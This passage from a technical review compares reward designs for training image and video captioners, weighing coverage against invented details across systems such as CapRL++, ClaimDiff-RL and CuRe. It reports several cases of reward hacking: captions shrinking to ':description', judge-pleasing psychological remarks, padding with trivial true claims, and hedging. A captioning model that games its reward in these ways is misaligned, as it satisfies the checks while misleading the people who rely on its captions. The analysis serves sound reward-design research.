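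The recall figures may also slightly overstate the captioner's coverage. Gemini-3-Flash helped write both the training questions and the new DREAM-1K references, so the captioner may have learned to mention the details Gemini tends to include. The gains on CaReBench are even bigger, so this can't be the main explanation.

Rewarding coverage doesn't always lower the share of claims that are true. On still images, a 3-billion-parameter captioner trained in the same way raised its coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7 on HAT, an image caption benchmark, while its factuality score went from 79.3 to 80.5. Video may be harder because the captioner has to infer what happens between frames, but the two experiments also used different base models and tests.

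### What filled CapRL-3B's longer captions

Ye and colleagues at Apple, who were developing a rival method, ran the most informative outside evaluation of this kind of reward. They gave the same tests to the released image captioner CapRL-3B and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| | Base model | CapRL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| CaptionQA | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| CapArena | −34.0 | −50.6 |
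| Average caption length | 131 | 403 |

CaptionQA has a language model answer questions from the caption, much as in CapRL's training. DCScore combines correctness and completeness against a reference caption. CapArena compares captions in pairs, and a captioner scores higher the more often the judge prefers its text.

The CaptionQA result shows that the captions, which were three times as long, contained more useful detail. Wrong or missing answers fell from 30.0% to 17.4%, which repetition or invention alone couldn't have achieved. But adding this detail took many words. CapRL-3B gained 4.6 points per 100 units of added length, while Ye and colleagues' own captioner, which has a more balanced reward, gained 5.0 points by adding only 44 units.

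Ye and colleagues blame CapRL-3B's lower CapArena score on excessive length and poor fluency, and one of their experiments supports this. When they removed the writing-quality part of their reward, their captions grew to an average length of 375 and their CapArena score fell from −12.0 to −51.0, almost exactly CapRL-3B's score. DCScore rose slightly. The judge seems to give lower scores to long, list-like captions even when they are at least as correct and complete overall, so the fall in CapArena score is weak evidence of invented details.

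Two sample captions give direct evidence of invention. One image shows a carved pumpkin at night. The base model wrote that the pumpkin's mouth was not visible. CapRL-3B correctly described an open mouth with leaves inside, but it also reported a hat or hair made of paper or cardboard, and a label with the number 4 that might belong to a shopping basket. A person's description of the same image has none of these. CapRL-3B also mentioned the surrounding leaves and plants under several headings before the caption broke off.

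The other image shows a bird on the head of a stone statue, with part of a stone hand reaching towards it. CapRL-3B correctly identified the statue as a man, where the base model had suggested a woman. It then described the stone hand as a gloved hand, probably a gardener's, and added black spots that were "possibly ants or insects".

Both captions contain useful detail, repetition and invention, and most of the inventions are explanations for something the model failed to recognise. But Ye and colleagues chose these examples to show a competitor's faults, and two captions are too few to show the usual proportions. The steady factuality score on HAT suggests that the share of false claims didn't rise much for images, although longer captions would still contain more of them.

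A proper answer would require splitting both models' captions into claims and sorting each as new and true, repeated, or false. Ye and colleagues came close to this with a measure that combines precision, coverage and writing quality, on which CapRL-3B scored 47.4 and its base model 46.2. Their main results give only the combined score. Separate scores would have been far more useful, since a large gain in coverage could be offsetting a loss in precision or writing quality.

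### Paying for events

*VideoCap-R1* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage using events rather than questions. Its captioner first lists the people and things in the video with their attributes and actions, then writes the caption. The reward adds together scores for following this format, for the list and for the caption.

The caption's event score does not include precision. A language model judges what share of the reference events the caption covers, and the score depends only on that share:

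$$\text{event score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if coverage} < \delta_1 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } \delta_1 \le \text{coverage} < \delta_2 \\ 1 & \text{if coverage} \ge \delta_2 \end{cases}$$

This reward does not penalise invented events. But once coverage reaches the upper threshold, mentioning another event does not raise the reward, so the captioner has less incentive to keep guessing than under plain recall.

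The reward does account for precision in the list. A program matches the listed actions and attributes with those in an annotated list and calculates an F1 score for each, weighted 0.6 for actions and 0.4 for attributes. A false action therefore lowers the reward if it appears in the list, but not if it appears only in the caption. This discourages false details in the caption only to the extent that the caption sticks to the list.

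Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on just 1,500 examples. On DREAM-1K, recall rose from 26.8 to 34.7 while precision stayed at 33.6. On CaReBench, recall for actions rose from 22.9 to 26.8 and precision fell from 49.5 to 48.2, while precision for objects hardly changed. This is a much better trade-off than in *CapRL++*, though the gains in recall were also smaller. Because precision on DREAM-1K did not improve, about 30% more correct events still implies about 30% more unsupported ones.

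Other runs suggest that much of the DREAM-1K gain came from the list score. With the list score but no caption score, F1 rose from 29.8 to 34.3, matching the full reward. With the caption score but no list score, it reached only 30.6. The caption score helped more on CaReBench and on the question-based benchmark VDC. At least in these single runs, the part of the reward that includes precision improved event descriptions most.

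The length of the model's output, including the list, fell early in training, then rose and levelled off. Meng and colleagues think the captioner learned to match its length to the content of each video. The upper threshold on event coverage may also have helped limit the length, because it removes the reward for further additions.

They also tried a looser caption score, in which the judge rated completeness and naturalness from 0 to 10. The captioner learned to add psychological remarks that the judge scored highly but that had little to do with what the video showed. This version still got the best result on VDC, 46.8 compared with 43.8 for the version that counts events. VDC tests captions with questions, and the remarks evidently didn't lower the score, presumably because no question was about them.

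### Adding a factuality score and a length penalty

A developer might try to keep the question-based reward and add a separate charge for errors. This is the approach of MVRCap, the captioner from *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Its reward has three equally weighted terms:

- **Coverage.** Each video has about 41 open-ended questions on average, spread over six topics such as actions, camera work and atmosphere. A judge decides whether the caption alone is enough to answer each one correctly, and the score averages the six topics' results.
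- **Factuality.** The judge compares the caption with a reference caption and lowers the score for errors about objects, actions or the order of events, depending on how serious they are.
- **Length.** The penalty starts at 1,024 tokens and reaches its maximum at 1,280.

The judge has no access to the video. It is instructed to look for contradictions with the reference, which protects true details that the reference omits but may also protect plausible inventions. For example, if the reference doesn't include whether the woman drank from the cup, a caption with an invented sip doesn't contradict it.

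The table shows the results when the developers left out one term at a time. The CAPability benchmark tests both correctness and thoroughness, and its video F1 is an average over four topics that involve change over time.

| Reward terms | VDC accuracy | CAPability video F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 45.23 | 30.95 |
| Factuality and length | 47.12 | 33.77 |
| Coverage and length | 47.85 | 34.12 |
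| Coverage and factuality | 48.72 | 35.84 |
| All three | 49.67 | 37.29 |

Removing the factuality score from the reward lowered video F1 by 3.17 points, almost as much as removing the coverage score (3.52). Removing the length penalty lowered it by 1.45. A factuality score is therefore worth adding to a coverage score, even when the judge has only a reference caption to work from.

The results don't show how many false claims the coverage term caused. F1 may have fallen without the factuality score because the captions contained more false claims or because they covered less, and the MVRCap paper reports neither precision nor a separate hallucination rate for these runs. Training without the coverage term still raised F1 by almost three points over fine-tuning, even though that reward gives no credit for content and might be expected to produce short captions with a low F1. Perhaps the fine-tuned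 captioner made so many mistakes that correcting some of them raised F1 more than any lost coverage lowered it.

### The earlier experience with CIDEr

A similar problem appeared when captions were only about nine words long. At the time, developers used reinforcement learning to raise a captioner's CIDEr score, which measures how much its wording overlaps with human-written captions. In the 2018 paper that introduced CHAIR, Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners trained by imitation with versions trained to maximise CIDEr.

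Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr scores of all five. It also raised the share of captions with an invented object for three of them, from 8.4% to 13.6%, from 8.3% to 10.4%, and from 10.8% to 12.2%. The share stayed at 17.7% for the fourth and fell from 15.4% to 14.4% for the fifth.

Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. In one of their examples, a captioner described a photograph of a bed as "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", although there was no cat. When they prevented the captioner from naming absent objects, it wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". The false caption received the higher CIDEr score, 69.7 compared with 52.5.

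CIDEr rewards coverage, but wrong words also lower the score. Caption length probably doesn't explain the result, because Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. Hallucination did depend on how the words were selected. For one model trained on CIDEr, 12.2% of captions had an invented object when the program searched among five candidate captions for the most likely one, compared with 10.8% when it took the most likely next word each time. The same search generally reduced invention in models trained by imitation. This suggests that CIDEr training had made some captions with invented objects more likely than accurate ones.

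### The case for coverage rewards

Supporters of question-based rewards can reply that errors do lower the captioner's reward, because a wrong statement leads to a wrong answer. The results for timing support this. *CapRL++* uses many questions about when things happen, and its captioner's score rose from 10.4 to 21.4 on a test of locating events from the caption alone. Vague or wrong timestamps would not have produced that gain, so questions do make a captioner more accurate about the things they cover.

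The reply fails for any detail the questions don't cover. To penalise the invented cat, a question writer would have to ask about cats in a clip that has none, but the questions come from models that have the real video, so they naturally concern what is in it. Even when a question does cover a detail, getting it wrong in the caption usually scores no worse than leaving it out, except that leaving it out allows for a lucky guess.

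Supporters can also point out that the obvious alternative, a reward for the whole caption, did worse. *CapRL++* tried two models as judges of image captions. With UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images and text, captions shrank until the captioner wrote only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they became long and only loosely related to the image. On 11 image tests in which a language model answers from the caption, the captioner averaged 38.4 when trained with UnifiedReward and 42.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 39.9 before training and 48.3 when trained on questions. These tests favour the question-based reward because they take the same form as its training, but a captioner that writes only ":description" would fail any test of coverage.

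The other argument is that useful captions have to be rich, and the best evidence for it comes from using captions as training data. *CapRL++* trained Molmo2-4B, a small vision-language model, on the same videos with captions from four sources. The model averaged 45.9 over eight tests with *CapRL++*'s captions, 40.6 with Tarsier2-7B's and 39.6 with GPT-4o's. *CapRL++*'s captions were therefore better training data overall, even if they included invented details.

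Most of that advantage came from three tests of finding a moment in a video, where the explicit timestamps in the *CapRL++* captions obviously help. On the other five tests, the lead over Tarsier2's captions averages only about 0.8 points. The image results are a cleaner comparison because the pictures stayed the same. When *CapRL++* rewrote the captions of two existing image datasets, a model trained on the new captions scored 2.0 and 2.8 points higher on average. Richer captions can therefore be useful even with some errors, at least for training other models. No run used equally rich captions with the errors removed, so the effect of the errors is unknown.

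People who read the captions may choose differently. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a film-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than about specific detail, and a study in which visually impaired people disagreed about which they preferred. A developer writing for such readers can't rely on a CaptionQA score, or on the captions' success as training data, to show that the extra detail is worth its errors.

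## What happens when the reward favours caution

A developer whose readers mind false details more than missing ones may choose a reward that punishes errors. If that reward ignores coverage, the best caption makes only the claim the captioner is surest of, because of how precision is calculated. Training on images has produced captions close to this extreme. Less predictably, captions have also become shorter and less complete when the reward included coverage.

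### Rewarding accuracy about objects

Nguyen and colleagues tried two rewards on InstructBLIP, the model that invented many more objects when they asked it for long captions. They trained only a sequence of 20 vectors that precedes each instruction, leaving the model itself unchanged. One run rewarded object precision, which is 1 minus CHAIR's per-object rate. The other rewarded the F1 of object precision and recall, which they call the Object Consistency Score. All figures are percentages.

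| Reward | Object precision | Object recall | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| Precision | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

On an image with five labelled objects, the original model would typically name three or four of them. After training on precision, it would name about one. Training on F1 instead gave almost the same precision and kept nearly all of the original model's recall.

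Captions still shrank under the F1 reward, from 110 tokens to 81 on average. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the lost text was mostly redundant or invented, and their object scores support this. Precision and recall imply that the trained captioner named about 80% fewer false objects and less than 2% fewer true ones, a total drop of about 23%. Prompting the original model to be careful worked much worse. Prompts such as "Describe only what is clearly visible" lowered the per-object hallucination rate from 25.8% to 20.9%, but recall fell from 71.3% to 63.1%.

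The F1 reward covers only objects, so it doesn't measure changes to the rest of the description. In one example, the original caption mentioned a skier passing orange flags. Nguyen and colleagues didn't mark the flags as invented, yet the trained captioner left them out. It also added that the snow created "a serene and focused atmosphere", and several of its other captions contain similar remarks. These remarks name no objects, so the reward can't penalise them. The 81 tokens may therefore contain less description than a reader would expect from that length.

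### Whole-caption scores

Precision rewards have an obvious loophole, and the training runs in *ClaimDiff-RL* show a less obvious one in rewards that score the caption as a whole and explicitly include coverage. The captioner started as Qwen3-VL-32B and first learned to imitate Gemini 3 Pro's captions of two million images. Reinforcement learning then used 10,000 of those images, with eight captions for each. The main runs differed only in the reward.

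For the whole-caption rewards, Gemini 3 Pro scored each caption from 0 to 10, using the image and a reference caption in one run and only the image in the other. Both runs soon reached high rewards. Hallucinations fell fast, but captions also got shorter and missed more facts. All of these changes were larger without the reference. The test prompt asked for 200 to 300 words, so the captioners omitted more facts even though they had plenty of room to include them.

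The loss also shows up in the F1 scores on CAPability's image tests. The table gives the scores for five of the nine categories and the average over all nine.

| CAPability F1 | After SFT | Whole-caption reward, with reference | Whole-caption reward, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.8 |
| Object categories | 81.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
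| Text in the image | 95.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
| Character identity | 44.5 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The biggest drop was in the number of objects. A count is easy to get wrong, and a captioner can avoid the risk by writing "chairs" instead of "three chairs". Results for camera angle improved, perhaps because every image has one and a short phrase covers it.

The trained models could probably still recognise much of what their captions no longer mentioned, so worse vision probably doesn't explain the drop. When they answered questions directly from the image, their average score over five benchmarks was 61.3 with the reference and 60.1 without it, up from 58.2 after SFT.

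The comparison may exaggerate the loss of detail because *ClaimDiff-RL* uses the checkpoint from training step 200 for every reward. Whole-caption rewards changed the captions quickly, so stopping those runs earlier might have preserved more detail.

### Why a request for coverage failed

The judge's instructions list coverage among five criteria and give no credit for length alone, but they don't call for short captions. They also include the rule "penalize hallucination more than omission", which explains some of the caution. Both runs used this rule, so it can't explain why the captioner omitted more when the judge had no reference.

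A more likely cause is that omissions are hard to detect, and in the earlier test of the judge, Gemini detected far fewer of them without a reference. This could shorten captions. Suppose the judge detects 60% of false details and deducts one point for each. It detects 40% of missing details with a reference and 20% without one, and deducts half a point for each. Leaving out a detail then lowers the score by an average of 0.2 points with a reference and 0.1 without one. Including a detail that is correct with probability *p* lowers it by an average of 0.6(1 − *p*) points. Including the detail is therefore better when *p* is above 0.67 with a reference, or above 0.83 without one. In the earlier example of ten uncertain details, the captioner would keep five with a reference and three without one.

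Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, found a similar effect with a smaller captioner, Qwen3-VL-8B. Their judge scores each caption separately for correctness and completeness, and adds a writing score with very little weight. The judge normally works from both the image and a reference caption. They repeated the training with parts of the reward removed and tested the resulting captioners on DecapBench, an image caption benchmark.

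| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Full reward | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| No reference caption for the judge | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| No completeness score | 87.9 | 55.3 |

Without the reference, recall fell below that of the untrained model, even though the judge was still scoring completeness. Scoring completeness evidently isn't enough to maintain recall if the judge has trouble detecting what a caption leaves out.

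Removing the completeness score lowered recall by 3.6 points compared with the full reward, but it did not cause a collapse like the one under Nguyen and colleagues' precision reward. One likely reason is that the correctness score deducts points only for claims that conflict with both the reference and the image, so dropping details the reference never mentions does little to raise the score.

The full reward raised both precision and recall, although it also scores whole captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the shorter captions to combining many local errors into one score. The results from Lu and colleagues suggest that separate scores and a good reference can prevent much of the damage without rewarding each claim separately. A whole-caption run with equal penalties for invented and omitted details would have been a useful test.

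### Comparing captions one difference at a time

The remedy in *ClaimDiff-RL* makes the judge record omissions explicitly:

1. Gemini 3 Pro receives the image, the captioner's text and a reference caption that it wrote earlier. It lists the differences between the two captions, such as the number of chairs or the wording of a sign.
2. For each difference, it checks the image and decides whether the captioner is right, the reference is right, both are right or both are wrong.
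3. It records any error on each side and rates its severity. A false claim is level 3, a missing or incomplete detail is level 2, and a fault of style or interpretation is level 1.
4. A formula turns the errors into a reward. The default weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.25 and 1.6.

Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the captioner's weighted errors, $E_B$ the reference's weighted errors and $W$ the highest weight. The relative reward compares the two sides:

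$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \times \text{clamp}\left(\frac{E_A - E_B}{W D}, -1, 1\right)$$

The clamp keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. A captioner scores above 0.5 if its errors weigh less than the reference's. The actor-only reward, named after the captioner's role as the "actor" in training, leaves out the reference's errors:

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{W D}$$

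Suppose the judge finds four differences in a frame of the kitchen clip. The captioner calls the red cup blue and omits a bowl that the reference mentions. The reference calls a geranium a fern and omits the woman's apron, both of which the captioner gets right. Each side has one false claim and one omission, for a total of 2.85. The relative reward is 0.5 and the actor-only reward is 0.55.

The reference also includes green wall tiles, but the captioner is unsure of their colour. If the captioner writes "green", the captions match on the tile colour, so there is no fifth difference.

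| Captioner's choice | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct colour | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| No colour | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Wrong colour | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Break-even probability | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Both rewards penalise omission, but the relative reward encourages more guessing. For a detail that the reference doesn't mention, the break-even probability in this example is about 0.55 under either formula, provided the judge counts the reference's omission as an error. The captioner can't see the reference, but over many images it can learn which details references usually include, which gives it more reason to guess about those than about others.

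The training runs fit this pattern. The relative reward produced the longest captions, kept missing facts low, and raised average CAPability F1 from 69.5 to 71.5. The score for counting objects, which whole-caption rewards had lowered, rose from 44.1 to 49.8. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in missing facts. Its average F1 was 69.3, close to the SFT result, but its scores for text in the image and for style each fell by more than two points.

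When the judge lists no differences, the actor-only formula would divide by zero. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives such captions a fixed neutral reward under both formulas. If they received full marks, a short, vague caption could earn the top reward by giving the judge nothing to dispute. An accurate caption that matches the reference throughout also gets only the neutral reward, but two long captions will seldom agree so completely.

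### Severity weights

A developer can adjust the balance between invention and omission directly by changing the weights. *ClaimDiff-RL* trained captioners with three sets of weights under the relative reward, before adding a penalty for hedging, and counted errors per caption on 160 images. The last column applies the calculation from the tile example to each set.

| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations | Missing facts | Break-even probability |
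|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the reward penalises a wrong colour no more than a missing one, so the captioner risks no extra penalty by guessing at any detail the reference is likely to mention. The run with equal weights has the fewest missing facts and the most hallucinations. Moving to the default weights removes 0.58 hallucinations per caption and adds 0.27 missing facts. Moving from the default to the stronger weights removes another 0.28 hallucinations and adds another 0.16 missing facts.

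The second step removes slightly fewer hallucinations per added omission, about 1.75 compared with about 2.1 for the first. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the reader. On a larger set of 3,000 images, the default weights did best on a measure that subtracts the reference's errors from the captioner's. The difference was 0.52 errors per caption for the default weights, 0.92 for equal weights and 0.86 for the stronger weights.

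The break-even probability is almost the same in the last two rows, but hallucinations fall by 17%. Training may be very sensitive to the weights, or some of the change may be random variation between runs. A developer should treat these weights as a starting point and count both kinds of error again after any adjustment.

### Hedging

A captioner can also protect itself without getting shorter, with wording such as "a possibly red cup". To apply its penalty for hedging, *ClaimDiff-RL* uses a program that looks for phrases from a fixed list, which includes "possibly", "seems", "hard to tell" and alternatives of the form "A or B". The program multiplies the reward by

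$$\exp\left(-0.1 \times \max(0, h - f)\right)$$

where *h* is the number of hedges and *f* is a free allowance of one for every 90 words, rounded down. A 200-word caption with six hedges has four too many and keeps 67% of its reward.

The penalty cut hedging from 1.75 phrases per 100 words to 0.89, just under the allowance, which is about 1.1 before rounding. Errors hardly changed on the 160 images, where hallucinations went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. On the 3,000 images, the captioner's excess of errors over the reference grew from 0.52 to 0.68, so the firmer wording may have made the captions slightly less accurate.

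A word list detects hedging only crudely. This one includes "around" and "about", so it could count "a scarf around her neck" as a hedge. It also misses a captioner that becomes vague by using general words, such as "a container" for the red cup. The judge may record that as an incomplete detail, but only if it detects the difference.

### Evidence from video

The evidence that training against hallucination shortens captions comes mainly from still images. In video, the clearest case is from Gao and colleagues, whose precision-only reward lowered recall on DREAM-1K from 38.8 to 34.6. Their whole-caption reward raised precision from 31.4 to 36.5 and left recall almost unchanged at 38.4. A whole-caption reward therefore doesn't always produce the large loss of coverage seen in *ClaimDiff-RL*.

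*Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* (2026) offers a mild counterexample. Its reward improved results on hallucination tests and also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on VDC, from 44.0 to 44.8 on average and from 48.7 to 49.5 for detailed captions. The gains are small, but they suggest that the reward did not cause under-description, since a serious loss of detail should have lowered these scores.

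LLaVA-Next-Video's results on ARGUS look more like the image cases, with a fairly low hallucination score and a very high omission score. But we can't tell whether preference training caused the omissions without scores for the same model before that training. Video could be more prone to the problem than images, because a judge has to search many frames to notice that an event is missing. A controlled comparison of whole-caption rewards with and without a reference, on the same videos, would help settle this.

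### Signs of under-description in training logs

A developer can check for under-description during training. Reward and caption length are usually already logged, but the other measurements need a fixed set of test videos with good reference captions.

- The reward rises while captions get shorter. This was the pattern under the whole-caption rewards in *ClaimDiff-RL*. It is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that useful detail is disappearing. With Nguyen and colleagues' F1 reward, captions lost a quarter of their length and almost no object recall.
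- The number of claims per caption falls. This can reveal a loss that length hides, for example when remarks about atmosphere replace details. Counting each type of claim separately is better still, since numbers and names may disappear while the total changes little.
- Hedges become more frequent per 100 words. A developer should also read some captions for vague nouns and missing quantities, which a word list won't find.
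- Precision holds steady or rises while recall falls. When Lu and colleagues removed the completeness score, precision was within 0.1 points of the full reward's, so a developer tracking precision alone would have seen no difference.

Checking early is useful because GRPO learns only from the captions it samples. Once all eight captions of a video leave out the colour of the cup, none can be rewarded for including it. Raising the coverage reward at that point may do little until the captioner happens to mention a colour again, so going back to an earlier checkpoint may be quicker.

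## Rewards that score invention and omission claim by claim

A judge that gives a caption one overall score can easily overlook what the caption leaves out. *ClaimDiff-RL* addressed this for images by having its judge list the differences between two captions. Other developers split the caption into claims, score false claims and omissions separately, and then decide how much each should count. A detailed example for video is CuRe (Claim-Level Rubric Rewards), developed by Gao and colleagues at Tencent and Tsinghua University.

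### How CuRe scores a caption

Before training, Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a reference caption for each video and splits it into claims. Scoring one of the captioner's own captions then takes four steps:

1. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, splits the caption into claims and assigns each to one of ten categories, such as actions, objects, attributes, camera work or lighting.
2. The same model receives up to 128 frames of the video and labels each claim as supported, conflicting or uncertain. Its instructions rule out common-sense inference and tell it to choose "uncertain" when in doubt. Only supported claims earn credit.
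3. Within each category, the model pairs supported claims with reference claims that describe the same fact. Each claim can belong to only one pair.
4. A formula calculates precision and recall for each category, averages them across categories and subtracts a penalty for excess length.

The matching instructions discourage vagueness. If the reference mentions a red cup, "a cup" can match it with a confidence of at most 0.5.

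For one category, let *C* be the number of claims in the caption, *S* the number that the video supports, *M* the number that also match the reference, and *R* the number of reference claims. The two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S-M)}{C} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M + 0.5\,U}{R + 0.5\,U}$$

where *U* is the number of true extra claims, *S* − *M*, up to a maximum of *R* − *M*. A true claim that the reference lacks therefore earns half credit for precision. It can also earn half credit for recall, but only while there are fewer such claims than reference claims still missing from the caption.

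Suppose the kitchen reference has ten claims, all in one category. A caption makes twelve claims, of which six match the reference, three are true but missing from it, such as the wiped hand, and three are unsupported, such as the sip. Precision is 0.63 and recall is 0.65. Gao and colleagues weight precision at 0.7 and recall at 0.3, so the reward is 0.633. Adding another matching claim raises the reward by 0.046, adding an unsupported claim lowers it by 0.034, and adding a true claim that is missing from the reference lowers it by only 0.002.

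Gao and colleagues limit *U* because, in their experiments, a captioner trained without the limit could raise its recall score by adding true but redundant details. They give no figures, but the effect follows from the formula. Without the limit, recall approaches 1 as true extras accumulate, even if the caption never mentions the missing reference facts. Adding 20 trivial true claims to the kitchen caption would then raise recall from 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.67 under the limit, and would lower the whole reward only slightly, from 0.633 to 0.627.

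The limit doesn't protect precision, which moves towards 0.5 as true extras accumulate. This helps a poor caption. If only three of the twelve claims match, one is a true extra and eight are unsupported, the same 20 trivial claims raise the reward from 0.30 to 0.44 even with the limit. The length penalty prevents this gain:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.2 \times \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\text{claims in caption}}{\text{claims in reference}} - 1.5\right)\right)$$

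The padded caption has 3.2 times as many claims as the reference, so it gets the full penalty of 0.2 and ends up at 0.24. The penalty also discourages guessing. Suppose the reference has ten claims and a caption has 15, of which nine match the reference and six are false. A guess at the tenth reference claim would be worth making without the penalty if it were more than 36% likely to be correct, but the penalty raises that threshold to 63%. But the penalty stops growing once a caption has two and a half times as many claims as the reference.

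Actions have the highest category weight, 1.8, because captions most often describe them incompletely. Objects and relations have a weight of 1.2, attributes and setting 1.0, and the other five categories 0.8. But CuRe averages within each category before applying these weights, so a claim matters more when its category contains few others. In a caption that covers all ten categories, the only claim about lighting affects precision more than four times as much as one of ten claims about actions. A captioner could exploit this by adding one very safe claim in each small category.

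GRPO still receives a single number for each caption, so judging claims separately doesn't direct the update at the false ones.

### CuRe compared with simpler rewards

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B first on captions from Gemini and then with GRPO on 8,000 other videos. The five reinforcement learning runs below started from the same fine-tuned model and differed only in the reward. "Plain claim scores" use ordinary precision and recall, with no half credit.

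| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | DREAM-1K F1 | VCapsBench accuracy | VCapsBench inconsistency | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.67 | 64.48 | 16.81 | 77.51 |
| Whole-caption reward | 36.53 | 38.35 | 37.42 | 65.18 | 15.65 | 77.27 |
| Plain claim scores | 42.03 | 35.99 | 38.78 | 65.08 | 16.59 | 78.03 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 | 66.03 | 15.08 | 77.76 |
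| CuRe recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 | 65.69 | 16.30 | 78.48 |
| Full CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 | 67.77 | 13.78 | 78.60 |

Compared with SFT, the full reward raised precision on DREAM-1K by almost 17 points and lowered recall by 2.5. The average reference has 6.3 events, so these scores imply that captions went from about 7.8 events each to about 4.7. Nearly all of the dropped events were unsupported by the reference.

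The VCapsBench results suggest that CuRe removed unsupported events from the captions without removing the details the benchmark asks about, so the captioner did not just become more cautious. Before SFT and CuRe, its captions led to 61.3 right and 10.2 wrong answers per 100 questions. SFT, which trained it to imitate Gemini, raised these to 64.5 and 13.0, adding both detail and errors. CuRe then raised right answers to 67.8 and cut wrong ones to 10.8, while slightly fewer questions went unanswered.

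Another test supports this. Seed 2.0 Pro answered questions from six video benchmarks using only the captions. It averaged 53.7 with CuRe's captions and 48.1 with the original Qwen model's. On TOMATO, which tests fine-grained motion, the score rose only from 21.5 to 22.9.

The two one-sided runs went less wrong than one would expect from their formulas. The recall reward has no penalty for false claims, yet precision rose by five points over SFT. One reason may be that a claim earns credit only if the judge confirms it in the video, so training reinforced captions that got the main events right. The limit on true extras also meant that padding could add little reward. The run definitions list the length penalty only for full CuRe, so it may not have applied to this run.

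The precision reward lowered recall by about four points, much less than the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues saw when they rewarded precision on images. Half credit probably helped keep the captions close to what the references mention. The run was also short (125 updates, one pass through the videos), and longer training might have shortened the captions further.

The comparison can't show which part of CuRe produced its gains. Full CuRe had higher precision than the run that rewarded only precision, which is surprising if recall credit encourages extra claims. The length penalty may explain this if only the full run used it, because DREAM-1K's short references favour captions with fewer events. The same doubt applies to CuRe's six-point precision gain over plain claim scores. Running full CuRe without the length penalty would help separate these effects.

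Each result also comes from a single run with one captioner, so differences of a point or so may be chance. The verifier and the captioner belong to the same model family, Qwen3-VL, and may make the same mistakes. If both mistake impact lines in a cartoon for spraying water, the reward will reinforce the error. The gains on tests that other developers built make this less worrying, but they don't rule out shared errors that those tests miss.

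### Matching in both directions without the video

VideoCap-R1's event score counts only how many reference events the caption covers. Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *OwlCap*, add the opposite check. Qwen3-32B, a language model with no access to the video, splits both captions into small units and calculates two shares:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{caption units that the reference supports}}{\text{all caption units}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{reference units that the caption covers}}{\text{all reference units}}$$

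The reward is the sum of the two, plus a score for following the required format. Invention and omission therefore have equal weight.

Because this judge can't detect errors in the reference, Zhong and colleagues remove them beforehand. They combine one model's account of the motion with another's account of static details, and a third model checks every unit against the video. They keep a caption only if at least 90% of its units pass. In a separate check by GPT-4o, 78.9% of units were correct before this filter and 96.5% after it. For reinforcement learning, they start from 12,000 captions in which every unit passed. They have the captioner describe each video eight times and keep the 6,000 videos whose scores vary most. This suits GRPO, which gets no training signal when all eight captions earn the same reward.

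Zhong and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned captioner with each reward. They report recall and F1 on DREAM-1K, from which precision follows.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 31.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Event score from VideoCap-R1 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 32.7 |
| Matching in both directions | 34.1 | 35.3 | 34.7 |

Two-way matching improved recall more than the reward for coverage alone did. This doesn't show that OwlCap's reward is better than VideoCap-R1's complete reward, which got most of its gain on DREAM-1K from its separate list score.

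Training on correctness alone gave an F1 score of 33.5, and training on completeness alone gave 33.7. Both runs improved precision as well as recall. As with CuRe, a short one-sided run that started from a fine-tuned captioner did not push it to an extreme. Training on correctness and completeness together still gave better results than training on either alone.

Filtering the references makes them accurate but not complete, so true details that they omit, such as the wiped hand, still count as errors.

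### Questions for omissions and claims for inventions

Question-based rewards, such as CapRL's, do not directly penalize false details that no question covers. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence in a training run on images, where the reward kept rising late in training while the share of correct claims dropped markedly. CapRL-3B also scored slightly below its base model on the paper's hallucination tests, 66.9 versus 67.8 (higher is better).

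Their solution keeps the questions for measuring omissions and adds a check on claims:

$$R = \alpha \times \text{completeness} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{correctness}$$

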